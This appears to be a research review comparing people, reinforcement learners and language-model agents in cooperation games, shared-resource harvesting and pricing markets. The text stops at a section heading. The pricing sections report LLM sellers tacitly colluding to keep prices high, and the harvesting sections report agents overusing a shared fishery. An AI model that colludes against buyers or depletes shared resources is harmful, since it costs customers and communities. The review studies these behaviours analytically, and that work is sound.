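The spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points. In three of the four conditions, cooperation rates varied much less among copies of Llama 4 than among people. Reshuffling the neighbours lowered people's cooperation on both networks, but it raised Llama 4's cooperation on the uneven network.

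The copies also reached their average by a different rule from people. People cooperate more when more of their neighbours have just cooperated, and this response depends on their own last move. The Llama 4 copies usually responded to their neighbours too, but often more steeply. On the grid with fixed neighbours, copies that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the copies with players that chose at random, the variety increased in most conditions, but the decision rules still didn't match people's.

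At least for this model, human results could have predicted how much a similar network of agents would cooperate with an error of 4 to 9 points, but they would be a poor guide to what happens if one neighbour starts to defect.

### Fixed and changing partners

Gao and Raffo (October 2026) tested whether models respond to a change of partners as people do. They had five small open models play 100 rounds with the same payoffs as in the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues. In the prompt, they called the choices blue and yellow and told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute the best strategy.

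People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Falcon's also stayed above 87 percent. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent.

The study is small, with apparently one run per model and condition and no statistical tests. Its models are old, and its "changing partner" was a copy of the model without memory. Still, the gap between 28.5 percent and the three models above 80 percent is probably too large to be explained by chance variation within a run.

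More capable models can fail to match people in other ways. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating.

In a second game, two players had to choose the same option to earn anything, but each preferred a different one. People typically alternate between the two. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even though it could predict the alternating pattern when asked.

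### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. The models played every possible match-up in one-round versions of four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. All the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, contributing in about a fifth of cases in the public goods game and cooperating about half the time in the other games.

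Li and Shirado had found that mainly reasoning models defected, so this result suggests that newer models without reasoning behave differently from older ones. The instructions may also have contributed, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points. For a model with that instruction, game theory's assumption of a rational player gives a better forecast than the human rate of 37 percent.

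Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make it in selfish players' interest to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

With a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If each defector owes the other player 1.5 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points, less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 points in compensation, more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

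A mediator chooses on behalf of any player who delegates to it. It can be set to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on which to use.

The other mechanisms were repeated play, in which each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and reputation, in which partners changed but each player could see the new partner's past. The table gives the average score on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common.

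| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, so theory doesn't predict their ranking. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models do better with rules whose effects are easy to see. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's history. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms, since the reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on what counts as good conduct.

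Experiments with people predict some of these effects. Like people, these models cooperated more with a fixed partner, although the older models that Gao and Raffo tested did not. People also cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, but raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent made little difference to the models' cooperation in repeated play. Reputation was much less effective than repeated play for the models, whereas in an experiment cited by Tewolde and colleagues, people tended to give more when help came back indirectly than when it came back directly. That experiment used a trust game and a different kind of indirect help, so the contrast is only suggestive.

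Agents built on the same model may have another reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. In follow-up work that Tewolde describes, cooperation generally rose when the experimenters told models that their partner made similar decisions. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or from random data.

### One forecast for all models

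Affonso's figures allow a rough test of how well a single number predicts the cooperation rates of 25 different models. Predicting the human rate in one-round games, 37 percent, for every model is off by 16 percentage points on average. Predicting 50 percent is off by 19 points, and predicting constant defection, as expected of a naive learner trained on one-round games, is off by 39.

The human figure is therefore the most accurate predictor, but only slightly better than the uninformed guess. No single number could do much better, since the best possible one, 38.5 percent, also misses by 16 points. Most of the error comes from differences between models, not from a poor choice of reference class.

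Narrowing the class to a model's direct predecessor doesn't improve the forecast on average. Ten of the models had a predecessor in the same product line among the 25, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 3 Flash. For these ten, forecasts based on the predecessor's rate miss by 19 points on average, and the human figure is equally inaccurate. The predecessor's rate misses by less than 2 points for Anthropic's two pairs but is a poor guide for most of OpenAI's and Google's. A developer can also deliberately change how a model plays by training it with rewards on the game itself.

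Human experiments are a better guide to how models respond to their partners. People tend to answer cooperation with cooperation, and 24 of the 25 models Affonso tested cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated than after it had defected. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, and the difference was tiny for GPT-5 Nano. Reinforcement learners that have settled on constant defection wouldn't show this response, but those that have settled on Grim would.

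Human data may also be more useful if each model is treated as one person rather than a sample of people. The cooperation rates of the 25 models have a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with 16 to 21 points for individual people in the network experiment. The games differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that an unknown model's cooperation rate is about as hard to predict as an unknown person's.

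## Harvesting a shared resource

Fishers who share a lake decide how much to take from a stock that regrows, whereas players in a public goods game decide how much to contribute. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language agents fish such a lake. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons.

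If each fisher takes 10 tons each month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. The fishers can repeat this forever, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the fishers take all 40 tons, or 8 each, which brings each fisher's total catch to 32 tons.

A single fisher still has a reason to take more. Suppose one takes 15 tons while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers only to 90 tons, and all five must cut their next catch to 8 tons each to refill it. The fisher who took more has gained 5 tons and lost 2, while each of the others has lost 2. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole loss, and so would have no reason to overfish.

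### Harvesting in silence

Ostrom, a political scientist, described a laboratory version of the problem in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool, whose return per token fell as the group invested more in it. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the pool, but the Nash equilibrium was 64, or 8 each.

These figures fit, for example, a safe return of 5 cents a token and a pool return of 23 − X/4 cents a token, where X is the total number of tokens the group puts in the pool. At X = 36, each token in the pool earns 14 cents. At X = 64, each earns only 7 cents, but no player can gain by moving a token in or out, because the other seven players bear part of the loss from each extra token.

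People who could not talk put in even more than 64 tokens at first. This was worse than the equilibrium, which they approached only slowly. In public goods games, people start out more cooperative than theory predicts, so a forecast based on those games would have been wrong here.

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010), five participants moved around a computer grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew faster where others remained nearby. The grid started with 210 tokens, and a patient group could collect about 665 in four minutes. Groups that could neither talk nor punish emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in their second and third attempts than in their first.

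Gathering is one of two related games in deep MARL. Its apples return after a fixed delay, so players can fight over them but cannot destroy the supply. Leibo and colleagues used the game to define a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single move. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired the game's tagging beam more often than agents trained where apples were plentiful. When the researchers matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

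Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the supply destructible. An apple's chance of growing back in each step is 10 percent if more than four other apples remain within two squares, 1 percent if only one or two do, and zero if none do. A single Q-learner with a small map to itself learned to harvest almost perfectly. Twelve learners on a larger map went through three phases:

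- For about 900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, they became better at finding apples, and the stock stayed healthy.
- They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through an episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had learned to shoot each other.

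In GovSim, all five fishers are copies of one language model. They choose their first catch before any discussion and talk after each harvest. Piatti and colleagues also described the same problem as a shared pasture and as a polluted river, and ran each model five times on each version.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
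| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |

The other models never kept the resource for the full year, and most typically exhausted it in the first month.

People, reinforcement learners and most of these language models ruined the resource, but skill had opposite effects on the learners and the models. The learners preserved the apples while they were unskilled and destroyed them once they became competent, whereas the weak language models destroyed the lake at once and the strongest sometimes preserved it. Silent human groups changed in the same direction as the learners, emptying the grid faster with practice. A GovSim group that ruins its lake doesn't get a second one within the same run, so the results don't show whether practice would make language agents better or worse.

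All the models in the table are now old. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 without letting the agents communicate. Four copies of the same model each managed a household that had solar power by day and needed electricity at night, and each could draw on a shared energy reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity running. The agents could not see how much the others had taken. Like a fish population, the reserve refilled fastest when it was at a medium level.

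All three models preserved the reserve when the group needed no more than the reserve's maximum refill rate. When the group needed 10 or 20 percent more than that, all three overdrew the reserve. In the 20 percent case, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

The success under abundance is weak evidence of restraint, because agents that asked only for what they needed would also have preserved the reserve. In the harsher case, the three models' early requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's maximum refill rate, almost the same as the group's need of 1.2 times. The figures ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, but the average suggests that the agents mostly covered the current night's demand and gave little weight to later nights.

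Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that selfish but far-sighted players, with a discount factor of 0.95 a round, would sustain the reserve even when each considers only its own service. Game theory's model of a patient, rational player therefore gives the wrong prediction here. The result matches the behavior of both silent human groups and reinforcement learners in their destructive phase, so it doesn't show which of the two is the better guide.

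### What talk changes

Communication distinguishes the two bodies of evidence better. Janssen and colleagues let some groups exchange text messages before each four-minute period. Their regression implies that a group that starts without communication collects about 290 tokens in its first period and 270 in its third. Once its members can exchange messages, it collects about 410 in the next period and 440 two periods later. Many groups agreed that nobody would harvest for a set time, so that the tokens could multiply. Nothing enforced these agreements, yet groups that had communicated in the first three periods still had good harvests after the experimenters closed the chat.

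Ostrom reports that participants in the simpler token game had also overharvested less after talking face to face, even though they then made their choices in private. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), which describes these experiments, questioned the assumption that people cannot make credible commitments without an outside enforcer.

The learners in Perolat's game could not send messages. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, whereas people who manage a fishery can. A forecaster who relied on such agents would have no evidence that a chat channel affects cooperation.

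Discussion helps language agents avoid overusing a shared resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10 percent of runs, overuse rose by 22 percent. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Communication also helped the people studied by Janssen and colleagues, but the sizes of the two effects can't be compared because Janssen and colleagues counted tokens collected, while Piatti and colleagues counted excessive catches.

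The timing of the talk also differs. Janssen's participants talked before they harvested and got a full grid every four minutes. GovSim's agents first talk after the first catch, when most of the weaker models have already exhausted the resource. GovSim therefore tests the effect of talk only in models that leave some of the resource after the first catch.

A larger doubt concerns why talking helps. Janssen and colleagues list several possible reasons it helps people, including a better understanding of the resource, new expectations about the others, peer pressure and group feeling. For GovSim's agents, understanding alone might explain much of the effect. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. If one of the five agents works out the limit and announces it, the others don't need to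 work it out themselves.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, a remedy from moral philosophy that means asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. It increased average survival by four months and the average agent's total catch by 29 units. To apply it, they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and they filled in the correct amount. Because the agents didn't have to ask the question themselves, they could have benefited from the number without any moral reasoning.

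Experimenters could separate the two explanations by telling every agent the sustainable limit and then comparing groups with and without discussion. If discussion still reduced overuse, the agents would be responding to each other's promises, which is the part of the human result that matters most for forecasting. If it made no difference, discussion would have helped before by letting agents work out the limit together, and a perfectly rational player could use it in the same way.

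### Fines, time-outs and territories

In some of Janssen's groups, a participant could give up one token to take two from someone else. People used this option, but when they couldn't talk, it had no measurable effect on the group's harvest. Those who lost tokens did not slow down, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether the others objected to their speed, their location or something else. They did slow down when the group had talked beforehand. But groups that had talked and punished harvested less once they could do neither, whereas groups that had talked without punishing kept their gains.

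Human evidence about punishment therefore doesn't transfer easily from one game to another, since punishment raises contributions in the standard public goods game even when players can't communicate. A forecaster who wants to know whether sanctions will protect a shared server or fishery has to pick the human experiment closest to that situation.

The learners' weapon worked differently, as a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. The agents first learned not to fire, since it earned them nothing. Once apples became scarce, they learned to fire at rivals, who could not eat while removed, and they kept firing even when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. In a version without the beam, the learners often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

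In a sense this solves the problem, but the agents did it by removing competitors rather than enforcing a limit. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the rest ruined most of the remaining map. Rewards became much less equal on maps with walled areas that one agent could easily guard, and on one such map the first agent to learn this kept its lead throughout training. People in earlier laboratory experiments also often divided a commons into territories. A fine of two tokens could not have produced the agents' result, because a person who is fined keeps harvesting.

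In their survey of fisheries and irrigation systems, Ostrom and colleagues found that long-lasting groups typically monitored their members and began with very small penalties, which grew for repeat offenders. The researchers found no case of Grim, the unforgiving strategy that some Q-learners reach in the prisoner's dilemma.

GovSim's agents could enforce a limit only by talking, and they rarely tried. About 1 percent of their remarks were excuses or reproaches. To test how robust their agreements were, Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o fish for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs the newcomer began with large catches and reduced them after the others talked to it, as might also happen in a human group. But the original four could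 not exclude the newcomer, so the experiment doesn't show whether language agents would prefer exclusion, as the learners did.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), gave language agents more options and information. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, can pay to punish another, sees how some of its peers have fared, and proposes a rule in plain language. The group then votes. The prompt doesn't explain how harvests turn into long-run payoffs, an omission meant to make it harder for a model to recall a strategy from its training text. People who share a real fishery also have to infer the effects of their catch.

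They report that models differ systematically in how well they sustain cooperation and form norms, and that punishment and learning from peers can produce cooperation in different models. They also checked their design against findings about people, such as the decline in cooperation when punishment is no longer possible. That check used simple programmed agents, which follow a numerical rule and copy successful neighbours. It supports the design of the simulated world, but it isn't evidence that language models there respond to punishment as people do.

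### Being recognized

People and deep reinforcement learners have also played the same game under the same treatment. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared them in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published a revised account, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. The game was Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river. Cleanup is more about maintaining a resource than harvesting one, but players are tempted to neglect the river much as they are tempted to overuse the resource in a harvesting game.

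In one condition, each of the five players had a different colour, and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the second condition, the other players all looked alike and their cleaning records were hidden. The 120 human participants cleaned far more when others could recognize them, and their groups collected more apples. The 120 trained agents showed the same difference.

Those agents were not naive learners, because the designers had added a concern for reputation to the reward:

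r = apples − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the designers corrupted the information about who had cleaned how much. The motive they had built in depended on this information, so the drop in cleaning is unsurprising.

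How the groups organized the work is better evidence for the model, because nobody designed that behavior into it. Both people and agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing the river. A player who sees a cleaner return to the orchard, and soon afterward sees fewer apples, can learn to take the next turn cleaning. Random exploration almost never keeps five agents in five separate stretches of river.

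Human experiments and multi-agent reinforcement learning lead to different predictions about how anonymity would affect language agents. The human result suggests that hiding names and records would make a group neglect or overuse its resource. Hughes and colleagues expect no such effect in most of the other deep MARL agents that cooperate in Cleanup, because those agents' built-in motives depend on how rewards or cleaning are distributed, not on who did what. GovSim's agents always saw each other's catches and the agents with the energy reserve never did, but the two simulations differ in too many other ways for a comparison to settle the question. Running GovSim once with names and once without would be an easy way to test it.

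## Setting prices against rivals

When sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) illustrates this with a simple market. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each names a whole-number price. Sixty buyers, each willing to pay up to 4, buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120. If one cuts its price to 3, it takes all the buyers and earns 180, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 3, each earns 90.

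With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If lower prices are available, the sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 1, where each earns 30. The buyers then pay 60 in total, instead of 240 at a price of 4.

Repetition can make undercutting unprofitable. If each round has a 95 percent chance of being followed by another, two sellers who always charge 4 can expect to earn 2,400 each. A seller who undercuts once, and whose rival charges 1 from then on, can expect only 750. When sellers keep prices high this way without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion.

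Pricing is where reinforcement learners are most likely to be a better guide to language agents than human experiments are, because Q-learners had already colluded in the simulated market where researchers later tested language models.

### Learning to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners sell slightly different products, so the more expensive seller lost only some of its customers. Each product cost 1 to make. The one-round Nash equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit was highest at the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each learner chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. Its table of scores therefore had 225 rows, one for each pair of past prices, and 3,375 entries.

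Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the equilibrium price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across the learning settings tested, Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the learners might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites several economists who argue that too little exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained learner to cut its price for one period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other learner cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods,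 but by then the forced cut had lowered the first learner's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Learners with no memory of past prices could not punish a cut, and they priced close to the competitive level.

Learning took 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the settings, and several million with more exploration. A shop that changes its price every hour would need 97 years to go through 850,000 periods, although a firm could train its learner in a simulated market first.

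### People in the same position

People also collude in pairs, but much less in larger groups. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) studied Cournot markets, where sellers choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises, and found some collusion with two sellers, output around the equilibrium with three, and no collusion with four or five. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments and found that collusion fell with each step from two to four sellers. The Q-learners' profit gain also fell, but more slowly, from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

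More practice doesn't seem to remove this difference. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had people play for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently so. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that talking helped groups of every size they tested to collude.

Werner compared people and Q-learners in the market with 60 buyers. People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new rivals in each game, while the Q-learners trained until their strategies stopped changing.

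| Average market price (competitive 1, monopoly 4) | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learners after training | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In two-seller markets, the learners colluded more than people did, even experienced people. With three sellers, people colluded as much as the learners by their third game. The learners' result with three sellers depends on their learning settings, which Werner had selected for good performance. Across all the settings, 53 percent of the strategies in three-seller markets were simply to charge the competitive price.

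The most successful learners used a version of Pavlov, charging 4 if everyone had just charged 4 or everyone had just charged 1, and charging 1 otherwise. This works well between two copies of the same learner but not necessarily with other players. When a trained learner faced one person, the average price was 2.61, about the same as between two people. When it joined two people, the average was 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also reports that prices were lower when people could hand their pricing to a collusive learner, or override its advice, than when they set prices alone.

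In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky.

### High prices from a prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit but did not explain how demand worked. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, and the instructions did not mention collusion.

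The instructions came in two versions. The profit version told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting version mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, prices were well above the competitive level under both versions. Under the profit version, profits were close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The undercutting version produced an average price of 1.69 and a Δ of about 0.55.

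The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit version said the same thing when Fish and colleagues asked them. It may have changed what they paid attention to. Agents with the profit version wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the games to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

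In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version of the test with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model newer than GPT-4. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79 and its Δ was about 0.43. A small reasoning model also colluded in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), even though the experimenters started it within 5 cents of the competitive price.

### Four sellers

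The two forecasts differ for markets with four sellers, because people in groups of four rarely collude and Q-learners often do. Lee had four language-model agents compete for 200 periods in a larger version of Calvano's market. When all four were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, they obtained 79 percent of the possible collusive gain. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obtained 72 percent, copies of a DeepSeek model 24 percent, and copies of GPT-5 nano none.

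The Q-learners' 56 percent differs from these four figures by 32 points on average, counting GPT-5 nano as zero. A forecast of no collusion, based on results from people, is off by 44 points. The learners are the better guide here, but a guess of 50 percent would have been just as accurate.

GPT-5 nano also failed to collude, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where the sellers lost too many customers. It rarely cooperated in Affonso's social dilemmas, so one might have expected it to undercut its rivals instead.

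### Identical products

Competition is more intense when products are identical, because the cheapest seller takes every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had seven learning algorithms play each other and themselves in such a market for 10 million periods. Prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. With PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, prices ended near that level in five of seven pairings.

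Two language agents could keep prices high in the same market if they chose a price every period and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when other agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differing products, and prices fell most when they hid the rival's price or summarized the history.

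A forecast based on Bichler's learners would therefore have been wrong for the first kind of language agent, while one based on Werner's Q-learners, which also sold identical products, would have been right. The results probably differed in part because Werner's learners based each price on the sellers' previous prices and so could punish a price cut, whereas three of Bichler's seven algorithms learned only from their own profits. A forecaster has to decide which learner a language agent resembles before using reinforcement learning results to make a clear prediction about prices.

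### Fairness or foresight

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) trace cooperation to reasoning about fairness, which would make language agents look more like people. In their Cournot game, two copies of Google's Gemini Pro each chose a quantity x to produce and earned x(15 − X), where X was their total output. In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn about 28 if both produced 3.75. In one game both agents began at 5, one cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75.

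Yao and colleagues describe the agents with a formula that resembles economists' models of human fairness. In this formula, an agent values its own payoff, plus θ times the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for producing a different amount from them. In the game just described, θ rose from 0 to 1. But they calculated θ from the agents' choices, so its rise is another measure of the cooperation and doesn't show what caused it.

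In the last round, an agent chose the quantity that earned it the most, which suggests a more selfish motive. Gemini 3 Pro similarly always defected in the last round of Affonso's games. The prompts also mattered. Agents told to consider only the current round played the equilibrium, and in a related bidding game the cooperative prompt recommended low bids and punishment for rivals who exploited them.

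Games with more players give better evidence for fairness. When agents could see only the total output, they behaved erratically and did not learn to cooperate, even though nothing else affected their payoffs. An agent that compares its own share with each rival's would need the individual figures, but so would a selfish agent trying to work out whom to punish.

### Same prices, different routes

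Calvano's result correctly forecast that two automated sellers might overcharge without instructions to collude, and someone who only wants to know that can ignore how they get there. But the result doesn't make learners a better guide than people, since pairs of people also collude. By their third game, Werner's pairs were charging prices about 61 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-4 with the undercutting version (Δ of 0.55) and GPT-5.2 (0.43) were closer to that level than to the Q-learners' 0.70 to 0.90, although the markets differ. GPT-4 with the profit version was closer to the learners.

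Reinforcement learners are a poor guide to how soon language agents will charge high prices. In one of Bichler's runs, a language agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after each sale and lowered it after failing to sell. The agent matched the program's price from the third period, and by the twenty-first both were charging the maximum. People are a better guide to the speed, since they raised their prices over a few dozen rounds in Werner's experiment. A regulator who relied on the learners might expect to have years to act, or might look only for firms that train their algorithms in simulated markets.

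A price cut against Calvano's learners almost always loses money, but language agents seem to punish cuts much less. Fish and colleagues estimated that when a rival's price falls by 10 cents, an agent with the profit version lowers its own by about 1 cent in the next period. This average covers ordinary price movements, so it may understate the response to deliberate undercutting. But when an agent with the profit version played one with the undercutting version, the undercutter charged less and earned more. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, and earned less than Claude and DeepSeek.

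The routes to high prices also matter for remedies. Calvano's learners nearly stopped colluding when they gave little weight to future profits, with Δ falling from over 0.80 to 0.16 as the discount factor fell to 0.35. Theory predicts this, and Fish and colleagues cite an experiment that found it in people. Yet when they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, its average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the undercutting version. They didn't specify how strong the preference should be, so a test with a stated discount rate would be fairer.

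Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices among Bichler's language agents, even though they had never trained in the market. This remedy could be correctly predicted from the reinforcement-learning results, because Calvano's learners used information about rivals' prices to punish price cuts.

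## The 11-20 money request game, a test that language models failed

Arad and Rubinstein introduced the 11-20 money request game in 2012. In its single round, two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If one requests 20 and the other 19, for example, they receive 20 and 39. A seller in a price war faces a similar problem, because it wants to go just below its rival's price but no lower.

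The game measures how many steps ahead people think. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not think strategically and here requests 20, the largest amount a player can be certain of receiving. A level-1 player expects that and requests 19, a level-2 player requests 18, and so on. Unlike the choices in most games, each request corresponds to one level.

### What rational players and people request

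No pair of fixed requests is stable, because the best reply to any number above 11 is one less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. Rational players must therefore randomize, and they will do so only if every request they use earns the same on average.

One of those requests must be 20. If nobody requested 20, a request of 19 could never win the bonus and would earn less than the certain 20, so nobody would request 19 either. The same argument would then rule out 18, 17 and every lower number. Since 20 always earns 20, each of the other requests in use must also earn 20 on average. If p(n) is the probability that the other player requests n, then:

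- 19 + 20 · p(20) = 20, so p(20) = 5%
- 18 + 20 · p(19) = 20, so p(19) = 10%
- 17 + 20 · p(18) = 20, so p(18) = 15%
- 16 + 20 · p(17) = 20, so p(17) = 20%
- 15 + 20 · p(16) = 20, so p(16) = 25%

These add up to 75 percent, so p(15) can be at most 25 percent. A request of 14 would be worthwhile only if p(15) were at least 30 percent. Nobody therefore requests less than 15, and p(15) is the full 25 percent.

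*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reproduces the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. The last column of the table shows what each request would earn on average against those students.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | People | Earnings against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
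| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

In equilibrium, players request 15 or 16 half the time, but only 7 percent of people chose either number. People most often requested 17, which was also the most profitable request against other people.

### Eight models, 1,000 sessions each

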